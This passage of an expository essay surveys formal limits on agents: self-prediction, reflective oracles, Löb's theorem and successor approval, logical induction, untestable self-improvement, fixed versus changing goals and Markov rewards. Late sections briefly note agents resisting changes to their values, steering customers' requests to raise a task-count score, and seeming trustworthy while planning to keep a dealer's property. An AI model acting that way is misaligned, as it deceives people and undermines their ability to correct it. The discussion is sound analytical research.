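3. If both machines have these settings at once, A's lamp is on exactly when it is off, which is impossible.

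The result holds for machines of any speed, whether or not their world involves chance. It doesn't assume that B tries to defy A, because B's question already requires B's lamp to be the opposite of A's. But the contradiction arises only because each machine has to predict the lamp that the other uses to answer. Wolpert's theorem allows A to infer B's conclusion if B cannot infer A's. It also allows each machine to predict which box the other will open, provided that their lamps don't influence the choice.

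### From self-prediction to AI safety

*Pessimism about AI Safety*, a forum essay by Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, uses self-prediction to argue that highly intelligent AI may be inherently unsafe. Its central argument is as follows:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were a method for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system will act safely, the system could apply the method to itself and predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects safety.
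3. So there is no such method.

They assume that a useful method would have to be simpler than the system it assesses, which is why the system could run it.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer no proof that self-prediction is impossible. They rely on the intuition that nothing can replace actually weighing the reasons. Lloyd's theorem does not supply the missing proof, because it allows quick predictions of particular deciders. The premises also fit together poorly, because a safety method only has to predict whether a decision will be acceptable, which is much less than predicting the decision itself. For example, a chess program that considers only legal moves can predict that its next move will be legal before it works out which move to make. Similarly, an agent may be unable to predict its exact choice and still be certain that the choice will be safe.

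The essay concedes that the argument does not apply to predictions that are merely very probable. People often make such predictions about themselves, and can be fairly confident that they won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the stakes call for provable margins of error. They also appeal to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, which they take to imply that whatever controls an AI system must have the same structure as the system. Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. Such a regulator can also respond in the same way to many different states, so it need not share the system's structure, just as a thermostat can regulate the temperature of a house without containing a copy of the house.

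Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing an AI system's hard-wired utility function would solve the prediction problem, although they regard such functions as a technological fantasy. So on their account, a fixed and known goal would make an agent easier to predict.

### Predictors that randomise

AIXI and similar models treat the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that these models require the agent to be larger than the environment and tend not to represent agents that reason about themselves. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, which give a consistent account of agents that predict themselves and one another.

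A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?" M may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle. If M always outputs either 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may choose its answer at random, with any probabilities.

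The last rule prevents a contradiction when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let D be a program that queries the oracle on whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than ½. D outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, then D outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

- If 1 − *q* were greater than ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes. Then *q* would be 1, and 1 − *q* would be 0.
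- If 1 − *q* were less than ½, the oracle would always have to answer no. Then *q* would be 0, and 1 − *q* would be 1.
- If *q* is ½, D outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

So the oracle can be consistent only if it tosses a fair coin. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that consistent answers exist for all programs at once, using the kind of fixed-point theorem John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. When agents use a reflective oracle to predict one another and each maximises its own expected utility, they play a Nash equilibrium.

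No program can be a reflective oracle, because a defiant program could then calculate which answer the oracle was more likely to give and make that answer wrong, as in Legg's construction against predictors that randomise. The oracle's answer about D is also not much use for predicting what D will do, because it leaves both outputs equally likely.

### Löb's theorem

An agent that acts on formal proofs might want to establish that its proofs lead to the truth. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that such an agent can establish very little of this kind within its own system. Let T be a formal system that meets the conditions of Gödel's theorems, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

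If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P but does not prove P.
2. Add "P is false" to T as an axiom, and call the result T′. Since T does not prove P, T′ is consistent.
3. T′ proves that P is false, and it also proves □P → P. It therefore proves that T does not prove P.
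4. T′ can go through the reasoning of step 2 itself, so it proves that T′ is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. So the supposition in step 1 is wrong.

Engineers cannot get around this by adding an axiom scheme to T according to which whatever the resulting system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, that system would prove every statement, including false ones.

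### Approving a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff apply Löb's theorem to an agent that considers building another agent or rewriting itself. In their terms, a type of agent *tiles* if it is willing to build successors of the same type, as identical tiles can cover a floor.

Suppose a machine A takes an action only if T proves that the action serves its goal G. G might be that the workshop never runs out of wire. A could build a faster machine B, which would have the same goal and would also act only on proofs in T. The difficulty arises as follows:

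1. A knows that B will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* serves G.
2. To approve B on these grounds, A has to prove in T that whatever B does will serve G.
3. So for each action *b* that B might take, A needs to get from "T proves that *b* serves G" to "*b* serves G".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only if it already proves that *b* serves G.

A therefore cannot approve B just because B acts only on proof. A could instead try to show that B will never take a harmful action by showing that T never proves such an action serves G. But a system that fails to prove some statement is consistent, so A would be proving T's consistency in T.

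A could check each of B's possible actions separately, but this would defeat the purpose of building B. Fallenstein and Soares discuss this problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). If A could predict in detail what a more intelligent successor would do, A would already be as intelligent as that successor. An agent therefore has to assess a smarter successor by reasoning about it in general terms.

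A can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. For example, standard set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so a machine that reasons in set theory can trust one that reasons in Peano arithmetic. But that successor can only approve a machine that uses a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

Some limit on trust is also useful, as Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* illustrates. In it, a machine wants to make one paperclip, with no deadline. Each day, it may put the job off if it can prove that a paperclip will eventually exist. If it could fully trust tomorrow's version of itself to ensure this, it could put the job off today. Every later version could do the same, so the machine would never make the paperclip.

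The obstacle can keep an agent from achieving its goal. If A has to leave the workshop and can get more wire only by handing over to B, it will fail, because it won't build B. Another machine with the same goal could build B on the basis of good evidence and succeed. A's demand for a proof in T stops it, and would still do so if A's goal could change or if B pursued a new goal. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they study such agents because formal proof is their best model of abstract reasoning.

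### Trust based on probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each statement's probability as the market price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices must be set so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a program can produce such prices, although it is far too slow for practical use.

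If a logical inductor kept making the same kind of mistake about its own future prices, a trader could exploit it. Over time it therefore comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, if φ is a mathematical statement, *m* is a later day than *n* and Pₙ is the inductor's probability on day *n*, then

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > *p*) ≥ *p*, approximately, when *n* is large.

For example, if today's inductor assumes that it will give φ a probability above 90% next year, it already gives φ a probability of at least about 90% under that assumption. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor never proves that its later beliefs are true. It only expects them to be about as reliable as their probabilities suggest. There is also no useful limit on how long the guarantee takes to apply. Sentences about the inductor itself cause no contradiction either. The probability it gives to "This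 sentence has a probability below 50% today" approaches 50% as the days go by.

Showing that an agent can trust its later beliefs about mathematics does not yet show that it can trust a successor's decisions. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description for research on tiling, reports only a "limited tiling result" for a decision theory that uses logical induction.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves some results about trust for agents that maximise expected utility. An agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version. The paper studies *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. In the paper's example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the agent gets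 $100, but only if it would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that decides only after seeing heads would rather keep its $10, so before the toss it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays after heads, so it has no reason to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation. They assume that its results depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then a policy without it that produces the same behaviour and does just as well. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust another version of itself, and because no powerful agent could feasibly choose its whole policy at once.

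An agent that chooses one action at a time may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably presses red on the other occasion, red is the better choice on this one too, although green both times would be best. Demski and colleagues show that such an agent doesn't prefer to modify itself if problems like this never arise. They call this condition "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", and look for conditions that would make the agent reason more realistically about its own decisions.

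According to the note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later theorem in *Understanding Trust* still requires the agent to be logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of its beliefs. The note tries to replace this requirement with logical induction. It claims that the advantage the agent expects from modifying itself shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. This result needs further conditions, such as a certain independence between the agent's choices in different situations, or a requirement that the agent keep exploring. Even if these proofs are correct, they show only that an agent would not modify itself, and such an agent could still be bad at its task.

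### Agents in a finite world

Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that designers can avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets by defining AI systems in terms of finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. Löb's theorem applies to formal systems with enough arithmetic to express statements about infinitely many numbers. An agent can state and answer its questions about success without such a system if its environment has finitely many states and it plans for finitely many steps. A can then check the claim "everything B might do serves G" case by case, because the number of cases is finite.

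For small problems this solves the difficulty completely. But the number of states grows exponentially, as in Bylander's planning problems, so in larger ones A again has to foresee everything its successor might do. Hibbard's point therefore shows that an agent in a finite world can avoid the obstacle in principle, but the agent may not have enough computing power to do so.

Limiting the length of proofs while keeping the arithmetic helps less. Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that a version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length. For any given limit, T can prove that no proof shorter than the limit leads to a contradiction, since there are only finitely many to check. But these guarantees generally need longer proofs as the limit rises, so an agent may be unable to certify a successor that can search through much longer proofs than it can. Hibbard also discusses how hard it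 is to prove ethical properties of AI systems, and proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

### Successors that defy the test

An agent could test its successors instead of proving things about them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic test could approve all real improvements and nothing else. Such a test is a program that takes the current agent and a proposed replacement, always finishes, and approves or rejects the replacement.

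Moser and colleagues prove that no such test exists by constructing a replacement that the test must judge wrongly. The replacement runs the test on itself, then scores higher than the current agent only if the test has rejected it. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way. The construction is similar to the one Melo and colleagues use to make a verifier fail. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and they claim no new techniques in computability theory.

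The same argument applies to a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains any, even if the program can read the code that produces the list. The list can contain one defiant candidate, which is an improvement only if the search program doesn't pick it, and otherwise only copies of the current agent. If the program picks the defiant candidate, it has picked a non-improvement, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement. Randomness doesn't help either. If a random test always finished and was wrong at most a third of the time on every case, an ordinary program could calculate the test's chance of approving each candidate and give the likelier verdict. That program would always be right, which the argument rules out.

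These theorems rule out a test that is never wrong in either direction. As with Majumdar's theorem, a cautious test can reject whatever it cannot verify. An agent with such a test will miss some opportunities to improve itself, but it can still improve many times. The proof holds regardless of whose goal supplies the score or whether the agent will have the same goal later.

The guarantees return if the test runs each candidate for a limited number of steps and the list of proposals is finite. The program can then try every candidate and pick one that scores higher within the limit. But this only guarantees a higher score on the limited test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of replacements, each of which raises the limited score and lowers the true one. In the workshop, a test that counts only the paperclips made on the first day could approve a series of machines, each making one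 more paperclip that day than the last but breaking down a month sooner.

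## Would an agent that can change its goal escape these limits?

Legg's method of building a sequence that defeats a given predictor also works on a predictor that changes its goal. Suppose a machine starts with the goal of naming the same bit as the last one it saw, with 0 as its opening guess. After every wrong guess, it switches between this goal and the goal of naming the opposite bit. Legg's method produces the sequence 11001100…, and the machine gets every bit wrong. A machine that kept either goal throughout would get every second bit of this sequence right.

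An agent that rewrites its goal still has a policy, and a policy can include any change that the history triggers. Cohen and colleagues point out that a single policy can behave one way on histories of fewer than 100 steps and another way on longer ones. If a program rewrites its own goal, its original code and its history determine the new goal, and so what it does next. If a person rewrites the goal from outside, that person is part of the environment, and we can count the rewriting as an observation. An agent that picks new goals by tossing coins has a randomised policy. Lattimore and Hutter's result that every computable policy does badly in some computable environment therefore applies to agents with changing goals, and so do the limits on predicting success.

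### A fixed goal for every policy

For any agent that changes its goal, there is also an agent with a fixed goal that behaves in exactly the same way. Let π be any deterministic policy, and define a utility function on complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would take at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets 1 whatever the environment does. No history has a higher value, so π maximises U. An agent that departs from π at any point gets 0, so any agent that successfully maximises U acts as π does in every environment. If π involves coin tosses, we can count their results as observations.

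This settles the fixity claim for the large class of tasks in which the environment and the condition for success depend only on what the agent does. The two agents succeed at exactly the same tasks in that class. The argument gives a precise form to Charlie Steiner's remark that a goal with programmed-in dynamics is equivalent to some fixed goal. In economics, Zambrano (2005) proved the related result that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's payoffs or beliefs can explain any sequence of actions as the choices of some utility maximiser.

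Suppose an agent works in an orchard from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. and can pick one fruit per hour. Until noon, its goal is to pick as many apples as possible. At noon, its program changes the goal to picking as many pears as possible. The agent picks four apples and then four pears. A fixed goal of maximising "apples picked before noon plus pears picked after noon" leads to the same behaviour.

The agent now also has a ladder that is useful only for pears. Moving it to the pear trees takes an hour, and afterwards the agent can pick two pears per hour.

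| Agent | Before noon | After noon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal changes at noon | picks 4 apples | moves the ladder, then picks 6 pears | 10 |
| Fixed goal: morning apples plus afternoon pears | picks 3 apples and moves the ladder | picks 8 pears | 11 |

The agent whose goal changes doesn't move the ladder in the morning, because it doesn't yet care about pears. So the obvious fixed goal no longer matches its behaviour, but U still does. U is 1 if the agent picks apples for four hours, then moves the ladder, then picks pears for three hours, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this fixed goal also ends the day with four apples and six pears.

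### Shah's objection

One could reply that U is a goal in name only. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses almost the same construction to criticise an argument about AI risk. According to that argument, a very capable agent will have no inconsistencies that people could notice and exploit, so we should model it as maximising expected utility, and such agents are dangerous. Shah replies that every policy maximises some utility function, so this description alone does not show that an agent is pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates the objection with a creature that just twitches, and so perfectly maximises a function that is 1 for histories containing exactly those twitches.

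If U counts as a goal, then so does the function that fits the twitching creature, and having a fixed goal doesn't distinguish one agent from another. A forum reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts his logic but suggests that a real goal should make behaviour easier to predict. U fails this test because we have to know everything the orchard agent would do before we can write U down. "Apples until noon, then pears" does help with prediction, but it can describe either one fixed goal with two parts or two goals in succession.

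Anyone who defends the fixity claim therefore has to say which functions count as goals. If every function counts, the claim is false wherever only the agent's actions matter. If only some count, the claim may be true, depending on which ones.

One possible restriction is to let a goal assign values only to the state of the world at some final time. Another forum post, *a simple toy coherence theorem*, uses goals of this kind. In the orchard without the ladder, such a goal can depend on what is in the basket at 4 p.m. Picking four apples and then four pears leaves the same fruit in the basket as picking the pears first, so no goal of this kind favours one order over the other. But an agent that switches at noon from the goal "apples in the final basket" to "pears in the final basket" picks the apples first.

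### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

In reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards, which are usually required to be *Markov*. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks such rewards can express.

Abel and colleagues consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. In the simplest case, a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set achieves the highest possible discounted total reward and every other policy gets less. They prove that, for each kind of task, some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any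 of the four directions will do.

A two-state example shows why. Suppose the workshop alternates between day and night shifts, and on each shift the machine opens the left box or the right box. The task is to open the same box on every shift, and either box will do. The state is the shift, so four policies depend only on the state: LL, RR, LR and RL, where the first letter is the box for the day shift.

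1. Let r(day, L) be the reward for opening the left box on a day shift, and so on. Let *w* be the total discount weight of all the day shifts and *v* the total weight of all the night shifts.
2. The value of LL is then w·r(day, L) + v·r(night, L), and the value of LR is w·r(day, L) + v·r(night, R). The other two work the same way.
3. It follows that V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL), because each side contains all four rewards once, with the same weights.
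4. Suppose LL and RR are both optimal, with value M. Then V(LR) + V(RL) = 2M. Neither of these values can be greater than M, so both equal M, and the mixed policies are optimal too.

So no Markov reward makes LL and RR the only optimal policies. No Markov reward can even make both of them better than both mixed policies, because the two sums are equal. If the machine's actions also affected which state came next, the weights would differ between policies. But if LL and RR were both optimal and each visited both states, both actions would be best in both states, so the mixed policies would also be optimal.

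A reward that depends on history expresses the task easily. The reward is 1 whenever the machine opens the same box as on the previous shift, and 0 otherwise. LL and RR then receive 1 on every shift after the first, while LR and RL receive nothing.

A machine with a Markov reward can still succeed at the task. If its reward is 1 for every left box, it always opens the left box, which is one of the acceptable policies. In general, any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. But the reward cannot express that opening the right box every time would have been just as good.

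This matters when the designer doesn't know exactly what the machine will face. Suppose one of the boxes stays locked at night. If the left box is locked, the machine has to open the right box by day, so r(day, R) must be greater than r(day, L). If the right box is locked, r(day, L) must be greater. No single reward based only on shift and box works in both cases, but the reward for repeating the previous choice does, provided that the machine can find out which box is locked. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a task may be expressible in each of several environments without any one Markov reward expressing it in all of them.

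They also give an efficient method for checking whether a Markov reward can express a task in a given finite environment. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them by a single action, and solves a set of linear inequalities to find a suitable reward if there is one. In experiments, they applied the method to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. Some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially constructed examples, although the exact shares depend on the environments.

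### When changing goals helps

A version of the fixity claim is true when goals are restricted to Markov rewards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the example of an agent on a grid that has to visit a coffee machine and then an office. The agent's position alone does not determine the reward, because reaching the office counts only if the agent has already been to the coffee machine.

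A simpler version takes place in a corridor of three squares. The coffee machine is in the left square, the office is in the right square and the agent starts in the middle. It has to go left the first time it is in the middle and right the second time. If its reward depends only on its square and its action, a successful policy can be optimal only if going left and going right are both optimal in the middle square. But then an agent that always goes right from the middle, and never gets any coffee, does just as well. So no reward of this kind makes success better than every form of failure.

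An agent that can change its goal doesn't have this difficulty. It starts with a reward for reaching the coffee machine and, when it gets there, replaces it with a reward for reaching the office. Each reward depends only on position, and the agent reliably completes the task.

But changing its goal gives the agent only one bit of memory, because its current goal records whether it has been to the coffee machine. A fixed goal works equally well if the agent keeps this record elsewhere. In practice, researchers often use a *reward machine*, a device with a few internal states that change when certain events happen. For the corridor, it needs one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee", and it gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the office while the machine is in the second state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes such machines as keeping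 enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into a Markov one, which standard learning algorithms can use. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent in an office has to complete three sub-tasks in a set order, and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for them.

Whether a fixed goal limits the agent in the corridor therefore depends on what the state includes. Changing goals helps if the state is only the agent's square, but makes no difference if the state also includes whether the agent has had coffee.

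### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate identify three broad classes of task that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. They count a task as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies correctly. They use this demanding standard because learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to compare imperfect ones.

The first class involves several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several only if the agent's preferences amount to maximising a weighted sum of them. Suppose a customer wants sets of one paperclip and one staple, so that only the smaller of the two totals matters. The machine can make ten paperclips, ten staples or five of each. With a weight of *p* for each paperclip and *s* for each staple, these are worth 10*p*, 10*s* and 5*p* + 5*s*. The last value is the average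 of the other two, so no weights can make it greater than both, even though five of each is the only option that produces any sets. A single Markov reward also can't give one objective absolute priority over another, except in trivial cases.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Most people would prefer a guaranteed $900,000 to a 50% chance of $2,000,000, even though the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Economists usually represent this by giving each extra dollar less value than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can give each extra unit of the agent's total reward less value in this way across all possible sequences of states and actions, at least when each step counts at least half as much as the one before. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent already has, which a Markov reward doesn't take into account. Some environments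 are exceptions, such as those shaped like a branching tree, where only one path leads to each state, so the state shows how the agent got there.

The last class is instructions about what the agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to where you started". In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise it for entering them. But no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment, because those states differ between environments.

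Skalse and Abate point out that learning algorithms already exist for many of these tasks. An agent can aim to complete as many sets as possible throughout its existence, and this goal is as fixed as the goal of making paperclips. The results therefore show limits of Markov rewards, which are only one way to specify a fixed goal.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related case about animals. It grants that a fixed function can combine several drives, such as hunger and thirst, into one number, but argues that some drives act as minimum requirements, which no single reward can represent if the agent maximises its expected total. It cites a 2022 proof by Miura that several Markov rewards together can express strictly more than a single one can, and experiments by Dulberg and colleagues in which agents with several competing "selves"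 did better than agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments. This is evidence for having several goals, but an animal or machine can have several goals and never change them.

### When a Markov reward is enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when this is true. They start with an agent's preferences between histories, and between lotteries that yield different histories with certain probabilities. Four of their conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

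- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if it is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both lotteries. The same goes for every other probability above zero.
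- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in its preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together, these guarantee a utility function *u* on histories whose expected value the agent maximises. They also guarantee a reward equal to the change in *u* at each step, so the reward for taking step *t* after history *h* is u(h followed by t) − u(h). This reward can depend on the whole history, so computing it may require a complete memory.

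For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the same step *t* comes before two possible continuations. The axiom requires the strength of the agent's preference between them to be multiplied by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. The preference can become weaker or disappear, but it can't reverse. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward *r* with

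u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

The task of always opening the same box violates the fifth axiom. After a shift with the left box, opening the left box again is better than opening the right one, but after a shift with the right box it is worse. So the preference between "left next" and "right next" depends on the previous step, which the axiom does not allow.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation whose meaning is the set of preferences it expresses. Two reward functions with quite different numbers can express the same preferences, and some notations can express more than others. The paper describes an extension by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) in which the agent takes account of a running total, so it can have goals such as keeping that total within a certain range. As with reward machines, the extra expressive power comes from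 keeping a record of the past, while the goal stays fixed.

### Doing whatever task someone assigns

The workshop machine could also have the fixed goal of doing whatever task its customer assigns. If the customer asks for paperclips on Monday and staples on Tuesday, the machine's behaviour changes as much as if someone had replaced its goal overnight. But its utility function is the same on both days. The function counts how many of the assignments in the history the machine has carried out.

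Daniel Dewey proposed a similar design for agents that learn what to value. A fixed rule uses the agent's history to determine how likely each possible utility function is to be the right one. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone delivering a sandwich. To behave sensibly, the drone has to judge each action by the utility function it will have afterward.

A machine whose goal is to complete assigned tasks differs from one whose goal itself changes. A pure paperclip maximiser has a reason to prevent a switch to staples. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) observes that most values would lead an agent to resist changes to them, and that an agent whose values change while it works has many opportunities to influence the change. The machine that completes assigned tasks has no such reason to resist a new assignment, but it may still have a reason to influence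 what the customer asks for. If its score is the number of tasks it completes, a hundred requests for one paperclip each would raise that score more than one request for a bridge.

The goal's designer also has to decide whose assignments count, what the machine should do if two conflict, and whether it should follow the customer's words or try to work out what the customer meant. If the designer gets these rules wrong, the machine has no reason of its own to replace them, although it can follow a correction if the rules require it to. It also has nothing to do when nobody has assigned a task. If it notices a leak in the workshop roof, it will fix the leak only if that helps with an existing assignment. The customer could tell it to look for useful things to do, but the fixed rules would then have to determine what counts as useful.

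The goal also gives the machine no new abilities. If a customer places it in the environment that Lattimore and Hutter's proof constructs from its policy and asks it to earn rewards there, it will still earn none. A customer could also ask it to make staples for their own sake, and not because anyone asked. The machine could make as many staples as someone who loved them, but whether it had done what the customer wanted would depend on why it made them.

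## Are there tasks that require caring about something else?

A customer who wants staples from a machine that values making them for their own sake is asking for a motive as well as a product. Such requests are rare, but people often want to know an agent's motives so that they can predict what it will do. If its goal gives it a reason to cheat them, they may refuse to deal with it. The agent may then achieve less of its goal than one that also cares about something else.

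### A trade with a transparent machine

Suppose a scrap dealer has 100 paperclips that will rust away over the winter unless she finds somewhere dry to keep them. She is willing to leave them in the workshop and let the machine keep 40 if it returns the other 60 in spring, when she will melt them down. The machine's goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist at the end of the year. It is *transparent*, meaning that others can read or predict its goal or decision procedure. The dealer reads its program and leaves the clips only if she predicts that it will return 60. No court would enforce the agreement, and the two will never deal with each other again.

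Suppose the machine always takes the action that leads to the most paperclips from that moment on. In spring, it would keep everything, because that would leave 100 paperclips in existence, while returning 60 would leave 40. The dealer predicts this and leaves nothing, so the machine ends the year with no paperclips. A machine whose program made it repay the dealer would end the year with 40.

The act-by-act machine is able to return 60 paperclips, but it fails because the dealer knows it wouldn't. Every transparent paperclip maximiser that decides act by act fails at this trade, whereas each environment in Lattimore and Hutter's proof defeats one particular policy.

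The machine would do even better if it could look trustworthy and then keep all 100. Whether this is worth trying depends on how well the dealer predicts. If she is right with probability *q*, a machine that repays gets 40*q* paperclips on average, and a machine that keeps everything gets 100(1 − *q*). Repaying is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

### Aims that suffer when people pursue them

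The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a very similar case in *Theories That Are Indirectly Self-Defeating*, the opening chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises a stranger a large reward for driving him home, but he can only pay once they get there. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so both know he won't pay, and the stranger leaves him in the desert.

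Parfit calls a theory of rationality *indirectly individually self-defeating* when trying to achieve the aims it gives people makes them achieve those aims less well. He sets aside people who are just bad at pursuing their interests, such as a thief who keeps getting caught. The stranded driver, by contrast, never chooses the worse of two actions, and is harmed by his disposition never to do so.

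Caring about something else can also matter when no one is predicting what the agent will do. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who believes that only happiness is good for her, but whose strongest desire is to write good books. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she is exhausted and depressed. If she cared less about her books, she would avoid this but find her work boring, which would be worse. The example depends on people enjoying work more when they care about it, so it doesn't apply to a machine that bends wire equally well whatever it feels, if it feels anything.

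One could object that the driver should just decide to pay. Parfit replies that the driver knows he never does what is worse for him, so he knows he won't pay, and he cannot decide to do something he knows he won't do.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) isolates this difficulty. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and the money will be in her account by ten tomorrow morning. She does not have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

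A day of illness would be worth it for $1 million. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She knows this in advance, so she expects not to drink it and doesn't intend to. The rules forbid her to hire a hypnotist, forget the relevant facts or arrange a penalty for not drinking. Kavka concludes that she cannot form the intention, or would at least find it extremely difficult, because intentions depend on reasons for acting. She has no reason to drink the toxin, even though she has excellent reasons to *intend* to drink it.

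Goldstein (2003), in *Examining boxing and toxin*, finds the same conflict in Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone or also take a small sum beside it. A predictor has put a larger sum in the box only if it predicted that she would take the box alone. Beforehand, she wants to be the kind of person who takes only the box. When it is time to choose, she wants an unplanned change of temperament so that she can take the smaller sum too.

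### A reason to rewrite the goal

Parfit does not think these cases refute the theory that people should do whatever is best for themselves. If the driver could make himself trustworthy, this would be best for him, so the theory implies that he should.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström apply similar reasoning to machines in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). In one of their examples, an AGI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it has no reason to keep the promise, and Alice can foresee this. They suggest that the AGI should visibly change its utility function so that breaking its word counts as a serious loss.

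The workshop machine could do this before winter. Its new utility function might count paperclips but subtract 100 if the machine takes the dealer's clips and doesn't return 60. In spring, keeping everything would then score 100 − 100 = 0, and repaying would score 40. The dealer can predict that the machine will repay, so she leaves the clips. The machine ends up with 40 more paperclips, a gain by its original standard, because it no longer cares only about paperclips.

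Miller and colleagues say that an AGI would want to change its utility function if it expects that doing so would better satisfy the original one. This is likely only if the AGI cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make the change.

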